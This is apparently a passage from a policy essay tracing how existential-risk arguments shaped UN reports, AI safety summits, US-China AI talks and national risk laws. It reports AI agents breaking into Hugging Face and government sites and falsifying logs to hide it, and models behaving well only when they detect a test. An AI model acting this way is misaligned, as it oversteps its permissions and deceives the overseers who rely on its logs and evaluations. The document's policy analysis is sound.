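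Respondents rated how likely each risk was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050, and how severe the impact would be. The survey team combined these ratings into an importance score. Respondents also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well multilateral institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate some of the risks. The table shows the two risks with the highest importance scores, followed by those closest to the concerns of existential risk researchers.

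| Rank | Risk | Importance | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inaction on climate change | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | Large-scale pollution | 36.0 | 4.6 |
| 10 | Large-scale war | 32.6 | 4.3 |
| 11 | Biorisks | 32.3 | 4.3 |
| 12 | New pandemic | 32.1 | 4.2 |
| 16 | Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 4.2 |
| 17 | AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 | 4.1 |
| 28 | Space-based event, such as an asteroid impact or solar flare | 23.4 | 3.6 |

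The survey team identified 11 "global vulnerabilities", risks that respondents considered both important and badly prepared for. These include pandemics, biorisks and AI. War and weapons of mass destruction are not among them, although nuclear war dominated the archive that Boyd and Wilson studied.

This is real analysis, but the method could hardly have produced Bostrom's ranking. Severity also had a scale of 1 to 7, so a respondent who gave pollution a 6 could put human extinction only one point higher. On Bostrom's view, they differ by a factor of millions or more. The 2050 horizon excludes nearly all the people he wants to count. The report defines a "global risk" as anything with "a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet", which covers a debt crisis as well as human extinction.

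Guterres wrote in the report's preface that "we owe it to future generations" to choose cooperation. The report otherwise shows little sign of the field's argument. It grew out of his 2021 proposal, specialists at the University of Denver assessed the list of risks, and UN officials approved it. Having just dealt with Covid-19, the UN would have had reason enough to ask what might come next, even without that argument.

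Unlike the Declaration, the report includes promises with dates. Guterres promised to set up a team on false information immediately, to finish standard procedures for responding to complex global shocks by December 2025, and to produce a second risk report by December 2026. All three are instructions to the UN's own staff. The procedures have the same purpose as the Emergency Platform he proposed in 2021.

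### What the UN has delivered by late 2026

The appointment of a Special Envoy seemed close at first. In October 2024, weeks after the summit, a senior UN official told a conference in Hamburg that Guterres would make it "in the coming weeks". Tilbury (2026) describes what happened next in *Future Generations in Global Governance*. She is a former Commissioner for Future Generations in Gibraltar and sympathetic to the project, so she has no obvious motive to exaggerate its failures.

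In June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post, and the proposed UN budget for 2026 left it out. Officials completed a job description and a budget proposal by July 2025, but the UN's progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and continuing reforms. In March 2026 the Assembly adopted new rules on how it creates and reviews the UN's tasks, but no one had been appointed by August.

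The refusal shows how governments ranked representing future people when the UN was short of money for many things, but it does not prove that they reject the idea. One new office would have cost very little compared with what Shulman and Thornley, let alone Bostrom, would have governments spend.

Some less visible arrangements have gone further. Tilbury reports that the Secretary-General's office is responsible for a network of staff across UN agencies who will promote long-term thinking, and that the office planned a first meeting for early 2026. Jamaica and the Netherlands, which led the negotiations on the Declaration, have formed a Group of Friends of Future Generations to press other governments to carry it out. The UN Futures Lab, an existing network, trains officials in foresight. These count as institutions, but weak ones, because they can encourage an agency to think about 2100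 but not require it to.

The most concrete response has come from the European Commission, which in March 2026 adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness and presented it as the European Union's contribution to the Pact. A named commissioner is responsible for the strategy. The Commission will check major proposals for their effects on young people and is developing an index of inequality between generations. Tilbury describes the strategy as concerned with housing, jobs, healthcare, inherited wealth and declining regions. Most of the people it would help are already alive, and fairness to the young explains it without any appeal to existential risk. The Commission plans to report progress in early 2028, ahead of the UN's review of the Declaration.

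## AI summits and international statements

In May 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the statement. The phrase "global priority" also appears in the title of Bostrom's 2013 paper.

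The company heads who signed were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Hundreds of others signed, including philosophers, economists, and experts on pandemics, nuclear weapons and the climate. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, "but notably not Meta", according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong.

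The sentence leaves out most of the 2013 argument. It doesn't mention future generations, the size of the future or the value of a small cut in risk. It covers extinction but not the stagnant or flawed futures that Bostrom also counts as existential catastrophes. It also puts AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, whereas maxipok would put extinction far above any pandemic that humanity could survive. Someone who cares only about the 8 billion people now alive could therefore sign it.

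That breadth was probably deliberate. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that they wanted to "open up discussion". The statement was one short sentence that gave no reasons, so people could agree with it for very different reasons. Their signatures therefore do not show that they accepted Bostrom's reasoning.

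Even so, the field clearly influenced the wording. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, and the signatories included Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supported Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Cambridge centre.

Leaders soon repeated the warning. In June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that AI's own developers had declared it an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. His claim was slightly stronger than the statement they had signed, which compared the priority of the risks, not their size. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted it in October, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk yet.

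In a speech in London that November, US Vice President Kamala Harris applied the word "existential" to harms to individuals. She asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. Bostrom had defined the word to separate the end of humanity from other serious harms, and this broader use removes that distinction.

### Bletchley and Seoul

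Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) reported that the United States and China both agreed to the summit's declaration.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities". It then says that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had agreed AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". This slightly overstates the agreement, because a catastrophe need not threaten humanity as a whole, and the declaration does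 not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

The governments at the AI Safety Summit accepted that people might lose control of AI. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, they said that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged these developers to be open about how they would prevent misuse and "issues of control". The governments did not require anyone to publish a test result or delay a model.

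Britain's own account comes closer to discussing existential risk. In the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the hosts said their purpose was to identify next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. A Government Office for Science paper on future risks, prepared for the summit, found too little evidence to rule out that such systems could pose an existential threat if people misused them or failed to control them, though many experts thought this highly unlikely. Bostrom counted the first atomic test as an existential risk for a similar reason.

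On the second day, a smaller group went further and recognised that governments and developers needed to work together on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, together with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. China, which had signed the declaration the day before, is not on the list.

The same ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, this time giving innovation and inclusivity the same priority as safety. But the ministers' statement that followed, from 27 countries and the EU, was more precise about danger than the Bletchley text. Ministers wanted to identify the point at which a model's risks would become "severe" without further safeguards. Their examples included a model that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and one that escapes human oversight, for instance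 by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China attended but did not sign.

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made the firmest promise of the summit series. Each promised to publish a framework setting out the risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those limits. But each company could choose its own limits, and no one could penalise a company for breaking its promise. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris, and most of the companies met the deadline.

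### Paris and New Delhi

France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and held it in February 2025. Around 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They wanted to narrow the gap between countries with and without access to AI, prevent a few companies from dominating the market, protect workers and limit AI's energy use. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but the main risk they promised to keep working on was the threat to reliable information.

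The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. A British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Neither country refused out of concern about existential risk, though Britain's reasons came closer to it.

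The US and the UK were willing to sign again at the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists both, along with China and the EU, among those that adopted the New Delhi Declaration. The first count was 88 countries and organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, presumably because some endorsements came late.

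| Summit | Words used for risk | Signatories and refusals | Commitments | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Cooperate on research; encourage developers to be open about risks | A voluntary testing plan and an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "Severe" risks, including models that escape human oversight | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers). China did not sign | 16 companies promise not to release models above their own risk limits | Company frameworks due by Paris |
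| Paris, February 2025 | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI; threats to reliable information | About 60, including China and India. The US and UK refused | Principles on access, competition, work and energy | Next summit in India |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Secure and trusted AI" | 88 at first, later about 90, including the US, China and the UK | Voluntary principles under seven headings | Shared resources that countries may choose to use |

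### From catastrophe to investment

The seven headings of the New Delhi Declaration show how the summit agenda had changed. According to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), they cover scientific research, training, security and trust, growth that also benefits society, efficient and resilient systems, wider sharing of AI resources, and access that empowers people. None is devoted to catastrophe or loss of control.

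In the text printed in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*, the governments observed that today's choices would shape "the AI-enabled world that future generations will inherit". Like the UN's Declaration on Future Generations, the text assumed that those generations would exist. The governments' main concern was that people should share in the benefits. A revised draft circulated to European delegations before the summit, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already opened with the same thought, so it was not a last-minute compromise.

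Indian accounts have the same emphasis. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the public broadcaster News On AIR, presented the outcome as a global consensus on using AI for "economic growth and social good". NewsX reported that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the summit a "grand success" and said India had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments. France's President, Emmanuel Macron, had similarly used the Paris summit to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", which seems a fair description of both summits.

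Part of the explanation is that Sunak had invited 28 countries to discuss a danger, while India was trying to satisfy three times as many. Many of the countries at India's summit had more reason to fear being left out of AI than being killed by it. Fortune reports that participants had hoped to stop the benefits going to a handful of American and Chinese companies. Governments had also changed. Sunak lost office in July 2024, and Donald Trump, who returned to the White House in January 2025, opposed international rules for AI.

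Catastrophic risk became less prominent from the early summits to the later ones, although the Bletchley text already started with opportunity and security was still on the agenda in New Delhi. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the Indian text as a set of voluntary principles for AI development, access, trust and cooperation. Such principles were easier to sign because a government that opposed global regulation could endorse them without changing anything it did.

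### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, chaired by Bengio, continued to focus on AI safety. More than 100 experts contributed to its second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appeared two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

The experts define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving at relevant ones, such as working for long periods without supervision. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a safety evaluation and still be dangerous after release.

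The International AI Safety Report gives no agreed probability that humans will lose control of AI. Some experts find any loss of control implausible, while others take seriously the possibility that it could end in human extinction. They disagree partly about how fast AI will improve, and the report says that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate sharply. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early, on thin evidence, could lead to useless or harmful measures, but waiting for better evidence could leave people unprotected when the danger arrives.

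The International AI Safety Report contains no expected-value calculation. It does not estimate the probability of losing control of AI, what humanity would lose or how far any measure would reduce the risk, and it leaves policy recommendations to governments. It comes closest to Bostrom's reasoning in the January 2025 edition, which describes one group of experts who consider loss of control only modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so severe. These experts are informally multiplying a probability by a stake, as people do with house fires, and this reasoning does not require counting people who have not yet been born.

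The experts refused to give a number. This avoided the false precision that Narayanan and Kapoor object to, but it also left governments without a way to compare AI with other dangers when deciding, for example, whether to spend the next billion on AI safety or on vaccines.

### The UN panel and the Security Council

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second scientific body, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others can discuss the panel's findings. Member states had committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future. The panel is to summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year without prescribing policies, and its work does not cover military AI. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second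 for New York in 2027.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Unlike the proposed Special Envoy for Future Generations, the panel has been established. But it covers AI in general, from jobs to human rights, so its existence is weak evidence that governments accept an argument about extinction.

The UN Security Council has discussed the graver dangers of AI. It held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement. On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the Council, and the Associated Press reported their warning that AI could be a risk to everyone. Such briefings do not oblige the Council to act. Both men also ran companies whose models had recently broken into other organisations' computers, so this warning carried a different weight from the statement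 they had signed in 2023.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The most concrete step of 2026 came outside the summit of ninety governments. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), later said the two sides held their "first dialogue" on AI within the eighth round of their trade negotiations. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, says Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led that meeting.

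Xi's state visit to Washington followed, and the two governments described the agreement differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and put the next exchange "in November 2026". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, also mentions the incident channel.

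Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology, including today's systems. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is about machines that far surpass people in nearly every field, so the shared word is no evidence that his ideas influenced the agreement. China did not adopt the American name, but its foreign ministry said it respected the wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

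The channel had few details at first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, set out what it would need in order to work:

- a rule in each country that makes AI companies report serious incidents to their own government
- an agreed threshold for when one government must tell the other
- technical staff to handle the messages

Without the first of these, a government might learn of an incident too late to warn anyone. The second is hard because reporting an incident can reveal what a country's systems can do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought both leaders should quickly learn of anything affecting the control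 of nuclear weapons.

In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met nine days later in Shenzhen, at a summit of Pacific economies. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate to keep AI always under human control. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump told the summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

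Bessent then said Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. An unwritten promise described by one side is hard to enforce, and "major" can be interpreted in many ways.

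As of early December, no published account had confirmed that the November exchange took place. UDN gave the date as the 27th and said officials were again preparing the agenda through the trade talks. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said only that the meeting was due that month. In that article, Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi expected to see each other again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

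### Argument, capability and accident

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running programs and visiting websites.) VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents also falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Agents also reached American government sites. Veja mentions similar reports about other laboratories, including Anthropic, which disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

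Two months after the first of these break-ins, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Triolo thinks one likely reason to use it would be an agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country, much like the recent break-ins. Bessent's topics for the dialogue are similar. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he names autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

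The timing does not prove that the incidents caused the agreement. Both governments also wanted something to announce at the state visit, and the 2024 talks show that they had reasons to discuss AI before any agent escaped. Chris McGuire, a former US security official quoted by VOA, suspects that September's modest results were close to the most the two countries could have agreed on. Still, the incidents explain the most specific part of the agreement better than anything else. Neither government justified the channel by the number of people who might live in the future, and two rivals with no interest in the distant future would still want to know whether an attack on a power grid was deliberate.

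Existential risk researchers have a stronger claim to have influenced the events of 2023. They supplied the idea of an extinction risk from AI, and people close to them wrote and funded the statement that leaders quoted. Bengio, who signed it, went on to lead the scientific report. But their argument had been in print for over twenty years by then without leading to an AI summit. The technology had changed more recently. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much more capable GPT-4 the following March. Hinton revised his forecast without needing a new theory of the value of future lives. He said in May 2023 that he had once thought AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

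AI systems became far more capable between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, but this alone did not keep catastrophe on the agenda. Governments wrote less about disaster and more about growth. Progress made AI look more dangerous to some governments, but it made AI look more profitable to nearly all of them. The July break-ins were different because people could see that agents had done something their makers had not authorised on other people's computers.

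The break-ins are also limited as evidence of existential risk. As far as anyone has reported, they killed nobody, and they fell far below every threshold used for a global catastrophe. Like nuclear false alarms, they show that one safeguard failed, but not how likely the rest are to fail. An official could want tighter security for AI agents after July 2026 without having any view about extinction. But without the previous two decades of arguments for acting before a catastrophe, it would be much harder to explain why 28 governments met in 2023 to discuss catastrophic harm that had not yet happened.

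## National strategies, laws and budgets

Summit declarations are not binding, but governments can pass laws and spend money at home. Many use a national risk assessment to decide which disasters to prepare for. Officials estimate the likelihood and impact of each danger, and usually publish some of the results as a national risk register. Dangers that they leave out of the assessment will probably be missing from their plans and budgets too.

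### How the largest risks drop off the list

Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, argue that national risk assessments omit almost all the largest risks and rank the rest using unjustified assumptions. To show how much the assumptions matter, they invented six risks with different probabilities and death tolls. They ranked these by expected deaths while varying the scenario (challenging or worst case), the period (one year or 50) and the discount rate (0% or 3%). According to their summary, the ranking changed in seven of eight analyses.

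A made-up case with two risks shows how this happens. Suppose storms kill 200 people every year, and an engineered plague would kill a million. The probability of the plague is 1 in 100,000 in the first year and rises by 1 in 100,000 each year as the technology spreads.

| What officials count | Expected deaths from storms | Expected deaths from plague |
|---|---|---|
| The first year | 200 | 10 |
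| 50 years, no discounting | 10,000 | 12,750 |
| 50 years, discounted at 3% a year | 5,146 | 5,032 |
| 50 years, no discounting, with a milder plague that kills 50,000 and is ten times as likely | 10,000 | 6,375 |

Over one year, the storms look twenty times as important as the plague. Over 50 years, the plague ranks higher because most of its danger comes late. A 3% discount rate narrowly puts the storms back on top because it gives later harm less weight. Choosing the milder plague also puts the storms on top, by a wider margin. All four rows are calculated correctly, but a minister who sees only the final ranking can't tell which row her officials used.

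Many governments present the results of their risk assessments as a coloured grid, with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. Each square covers a wide range of numbers, so the grid can hide large differences between risks. Three of Boyd and Wilson's six risks fall close together in the highest-priority corner, although one of them, D, has 20 times the expected deaths of another, B. Boyd and Wilson would instead rank risks by expected deaths and state the assumptions behind the ranking.

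A 2023 study by Kevin Kohler, cited by Boyd and Wilson, found that Covid-19 had already exceeded the worst pandemic scenario in most national risk assessments. Only Switzerland and the Netherlands had impact categories that went roughly that high, and even these would put a much deadlier pandemic in the same category as Covid-19.

Dangers beyond that scale hardly appear. Boyd and Wilson examined five national assessments and Kohler examined nine, and they found few global catastrophic risks, if any, in each. Norwegian officials mentioned in one sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but did not discuss the global effects.

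The time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Boyd and Wilson estimate that several existential risks each have more expected deaths than all the usual natural hazards combined, even over a single year and counting only people alive now. The superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100, for example, is about 0.013% a year. In Britain, with 69 million people, that is nearly 9,000 expected deaths a year, over five times the number who die on the roads. Boyd and Wilson therefore think that officials can put these risks on the list without accepting longtermism, and that mentioning it may make them less willing to do so.

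The 9,000 figure is only as reliable as the 1% estimate, which has no track record behind it. Boyd and Wilson reply that officials already publish shaky numbers. Swiss assessors put the yearly chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015, and at 1 in 1,700 five years later. This is a good reason not to leave out a risk because its probability is uncertain, but it doesn't help an official decide what probability to use. The European Commission recommends including any risk, however rare, that could cost more than 0.6% of national income, and ideally looking 25 to 35 years ahead.

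### The American law of 2022

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence bill. The act defines the field's two main terms in Title 6 of the US Code, which covers domestic security. An existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A global catastrophic risk is a risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

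US law defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does, because it covers only extinction. A collapse without recovery would count only as a global catastrophe, which the law defines without a threshold in deaths or dollars.

Congress weakened the bill before passing it. *Senate Report 117-254* describes a version that would have created an interagency committee to identify the full range of catastrophic and existential risks. Under the final law, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate the work, and the Secretary gets no new powers beyond that coordination. An earlier text also included threats that could "lead to human extinction" in its definition of catastrophic and existential threats. The final definition drops those words and adds the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", which is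 much closer to FEMA's usual work.

The law still creates real duties:

- The Secretary must send Congress a report within a year, and another every ten years, with expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years.
- The Secretary must add a strategy to federal emergency plans for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe.
- FEMA must lead a national exercise to test the strategy within a year of its completion.
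- The Secretary must report to Congress on the exercise within another year.

The U.S. Code requires the strategy's planners to assume that the catastrophe has knocked out or destroyed several levels of infrastructure and left state and local governments largely inoperable. They must also assume that the armed forces are fighting a war or otherwise can't help much. These assumptions are sensible for a nuclear war, and they describe conditions far worse than any FEMA faces in a hurricane season.

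### RAND's assessment

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the published evidence on six hazards. The Department of Homeland Security asked RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, to make the assessment.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
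| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Warming above 4°C | Less than 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemic | No overall figure; natural pandemics will become more common | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for engineered ones |
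| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, poor on when, where and with what global effects |

They conclude that human activity has been increasing global catastrophic risk and will probably keep increasing it over the next decade, while the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay level or fall.

On these figures, the chance of a supereruption in the next 30 years is about 0.2%, nearly 700 times the chance of a large asteroid impact, which is about 3 in a million. Probability alone is a poor guide to government spending, however, because people may be able to deflect an asteroid, whereas Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to stop a supereruption.

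Congress asked for an estimate of total risk over 30 years. Willis and colleagues did not list this among their tasks, and they explain why they do not focus on probabilities. Expert estimates of the probability of nuclear war range from almost nothing to over 80%, so a total would have been mostly guesswork. But without one, a member of Congress can't tell from the assessment whether the total risk is closer to 1% or 20%.

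The field clearly influenced the assessment. Willis and colleagues trace the growth of academic research on existential risk to Bostrom's 2002 paper, and they thank Jason Matheny for advice. Matheny had estimated the value of preventing extinction in 2007, and by 2024 he was running RAND. But they don't accept Bostrom's ranking. They write that even if a risk is existential, this "does not necessarily mean that it should be the only priority in public policy", and that governments may have to balance it against harms that fall mainly on vulnerable communities. They also point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and heart disease over 20 million, so ordinary illnesses pass a threshold of 10 million deaths every year.

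In their review *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the Cambridge researchers Sundaram and Mani welcome the law as a sign of the subject's importance but find Congress's criteria for its list of threats unclear.

FEMA does not appear to have published the strategy, and the law sets no deadline for it. The deadlines for the exercise and the final report start only when the strategy is complete, so neither can be overdue before then.

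FEMA's future has also been in doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026) records that Trump called for the end of the agency in its current form on the fourth day of his second term. In March 2025 he ordered a new National Resilience Strategy within 90 days and, as MeriTalk reported, began to shift responsibility for disasters to state and local governments. That shift may suit floods and fires, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2022 law, which requires planners to assume that those governments have mostly stopped working.

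### Discount rates and a voluntary accord

A less publicized change, to the discount rates used in assessing regulations, could have affected far more decisions. American agencies follow the White House's Circular A-4 when they compare a regulation's costs and benefits. The 2003 version set annual rates of 3% and 7% for discounting future benefits. The Biden administration replaced both with 2% in November 2023, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The rate was lower for the distant future, at 1.1% for effects between 2164 and 2172, according to the National Law Review.

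Consider a rule that will prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years.

- At 7%, it is worth $1,152 today.
- At 3%, it is worth about $52,000.
- At 2%, it is worth about $138,000.

The revision therefore made a benefit a century away count for at least 120 times as much as it did at a 7% discount rate. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the revision also recommended a global point of view, so an agency could count benefits to foreigners.

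This was a large gain for future generations, but officials based it on interest rates and newer economic research. It also falls far short of what Bostrom's calculation requires. Even at a discount rate of 1.1%, an endless future of constant wellbeing would be worth only about 91 years of it.

The new rates applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. That month, Trump ordered his officials to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version, and they rescinded it in February. A future administration could reverse this just as quickly, so presidential guidance is a weak way to protect future generations.

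Trump has preferred to seek promises from AI companies rather than regulate them. On 29 September 2026 he signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Two months earlier, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which is enough to explain the demand for better controls, even without concern about extinction.

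### Britain's longer list

The British government's 2021 Integrated Review of security and foreign policy promised a national resilience strategy for withstanding and recovering from disasters. It also raised the ceiling on Britain's nuclear warheads to 260, abandoning an earlier plan to reduce the stockpile to 180. Ministers made this decision as a matter of national defence, because they thought it would deter attacks. Whether it raises or lowers existential risk is debatable.

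The House of Lords held an inquiry that year into how Britain plans for extreme risks. Researchers from the field had unusually good access to it. The cosmologist Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, sat on the committee. Hilton, who was affiliated with the same centre, used 12 interviews with civil servants in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to argue that the government's risk assessment paid too little attention to dangers that were improbable or hard to estimate. The committee's report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, called for officials to look further ahead and publish more of what they knew.

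The government partly agreed. It now assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two. It still assesses deliberate attacks over two years, so the made-up plague above, which does most of its damage after 2050, would barely count in the assessment.

Britain's January 2025 National Risk Register lists 89 risks. Its worst pandemic scenario involves up to 840,000 deaths, but its top category for deaths begins at just over 1,000. An explosion that killed 1,100 people would therefore get the same score for deaths as the pandemic or human extinction. Slower problems, including the general advance of AI, are in a separate analysis of "chronic risks", which the government published in July 2025 alongside a Resilience Action Plan. The government also ran a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, that autumn. The United States has not yet held the exercise that its law requires.

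In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name fits what the institute had mostly been doing, though some people took it as a retreat from existential risk. In July the institute announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

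### Fifty people or a billion dollars

AI laws contain the most precise official definitions of catastrophe. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

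- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a harm threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, and it takes effect in January 2027.

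The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk as a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the European market or harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computer operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks. An accompanying voluntary code of practice lists four systemic risks, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction.

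The thresholds in deaths are a very long way from extinction.

| Definition | Deaths | How many times more people would die in extinction |
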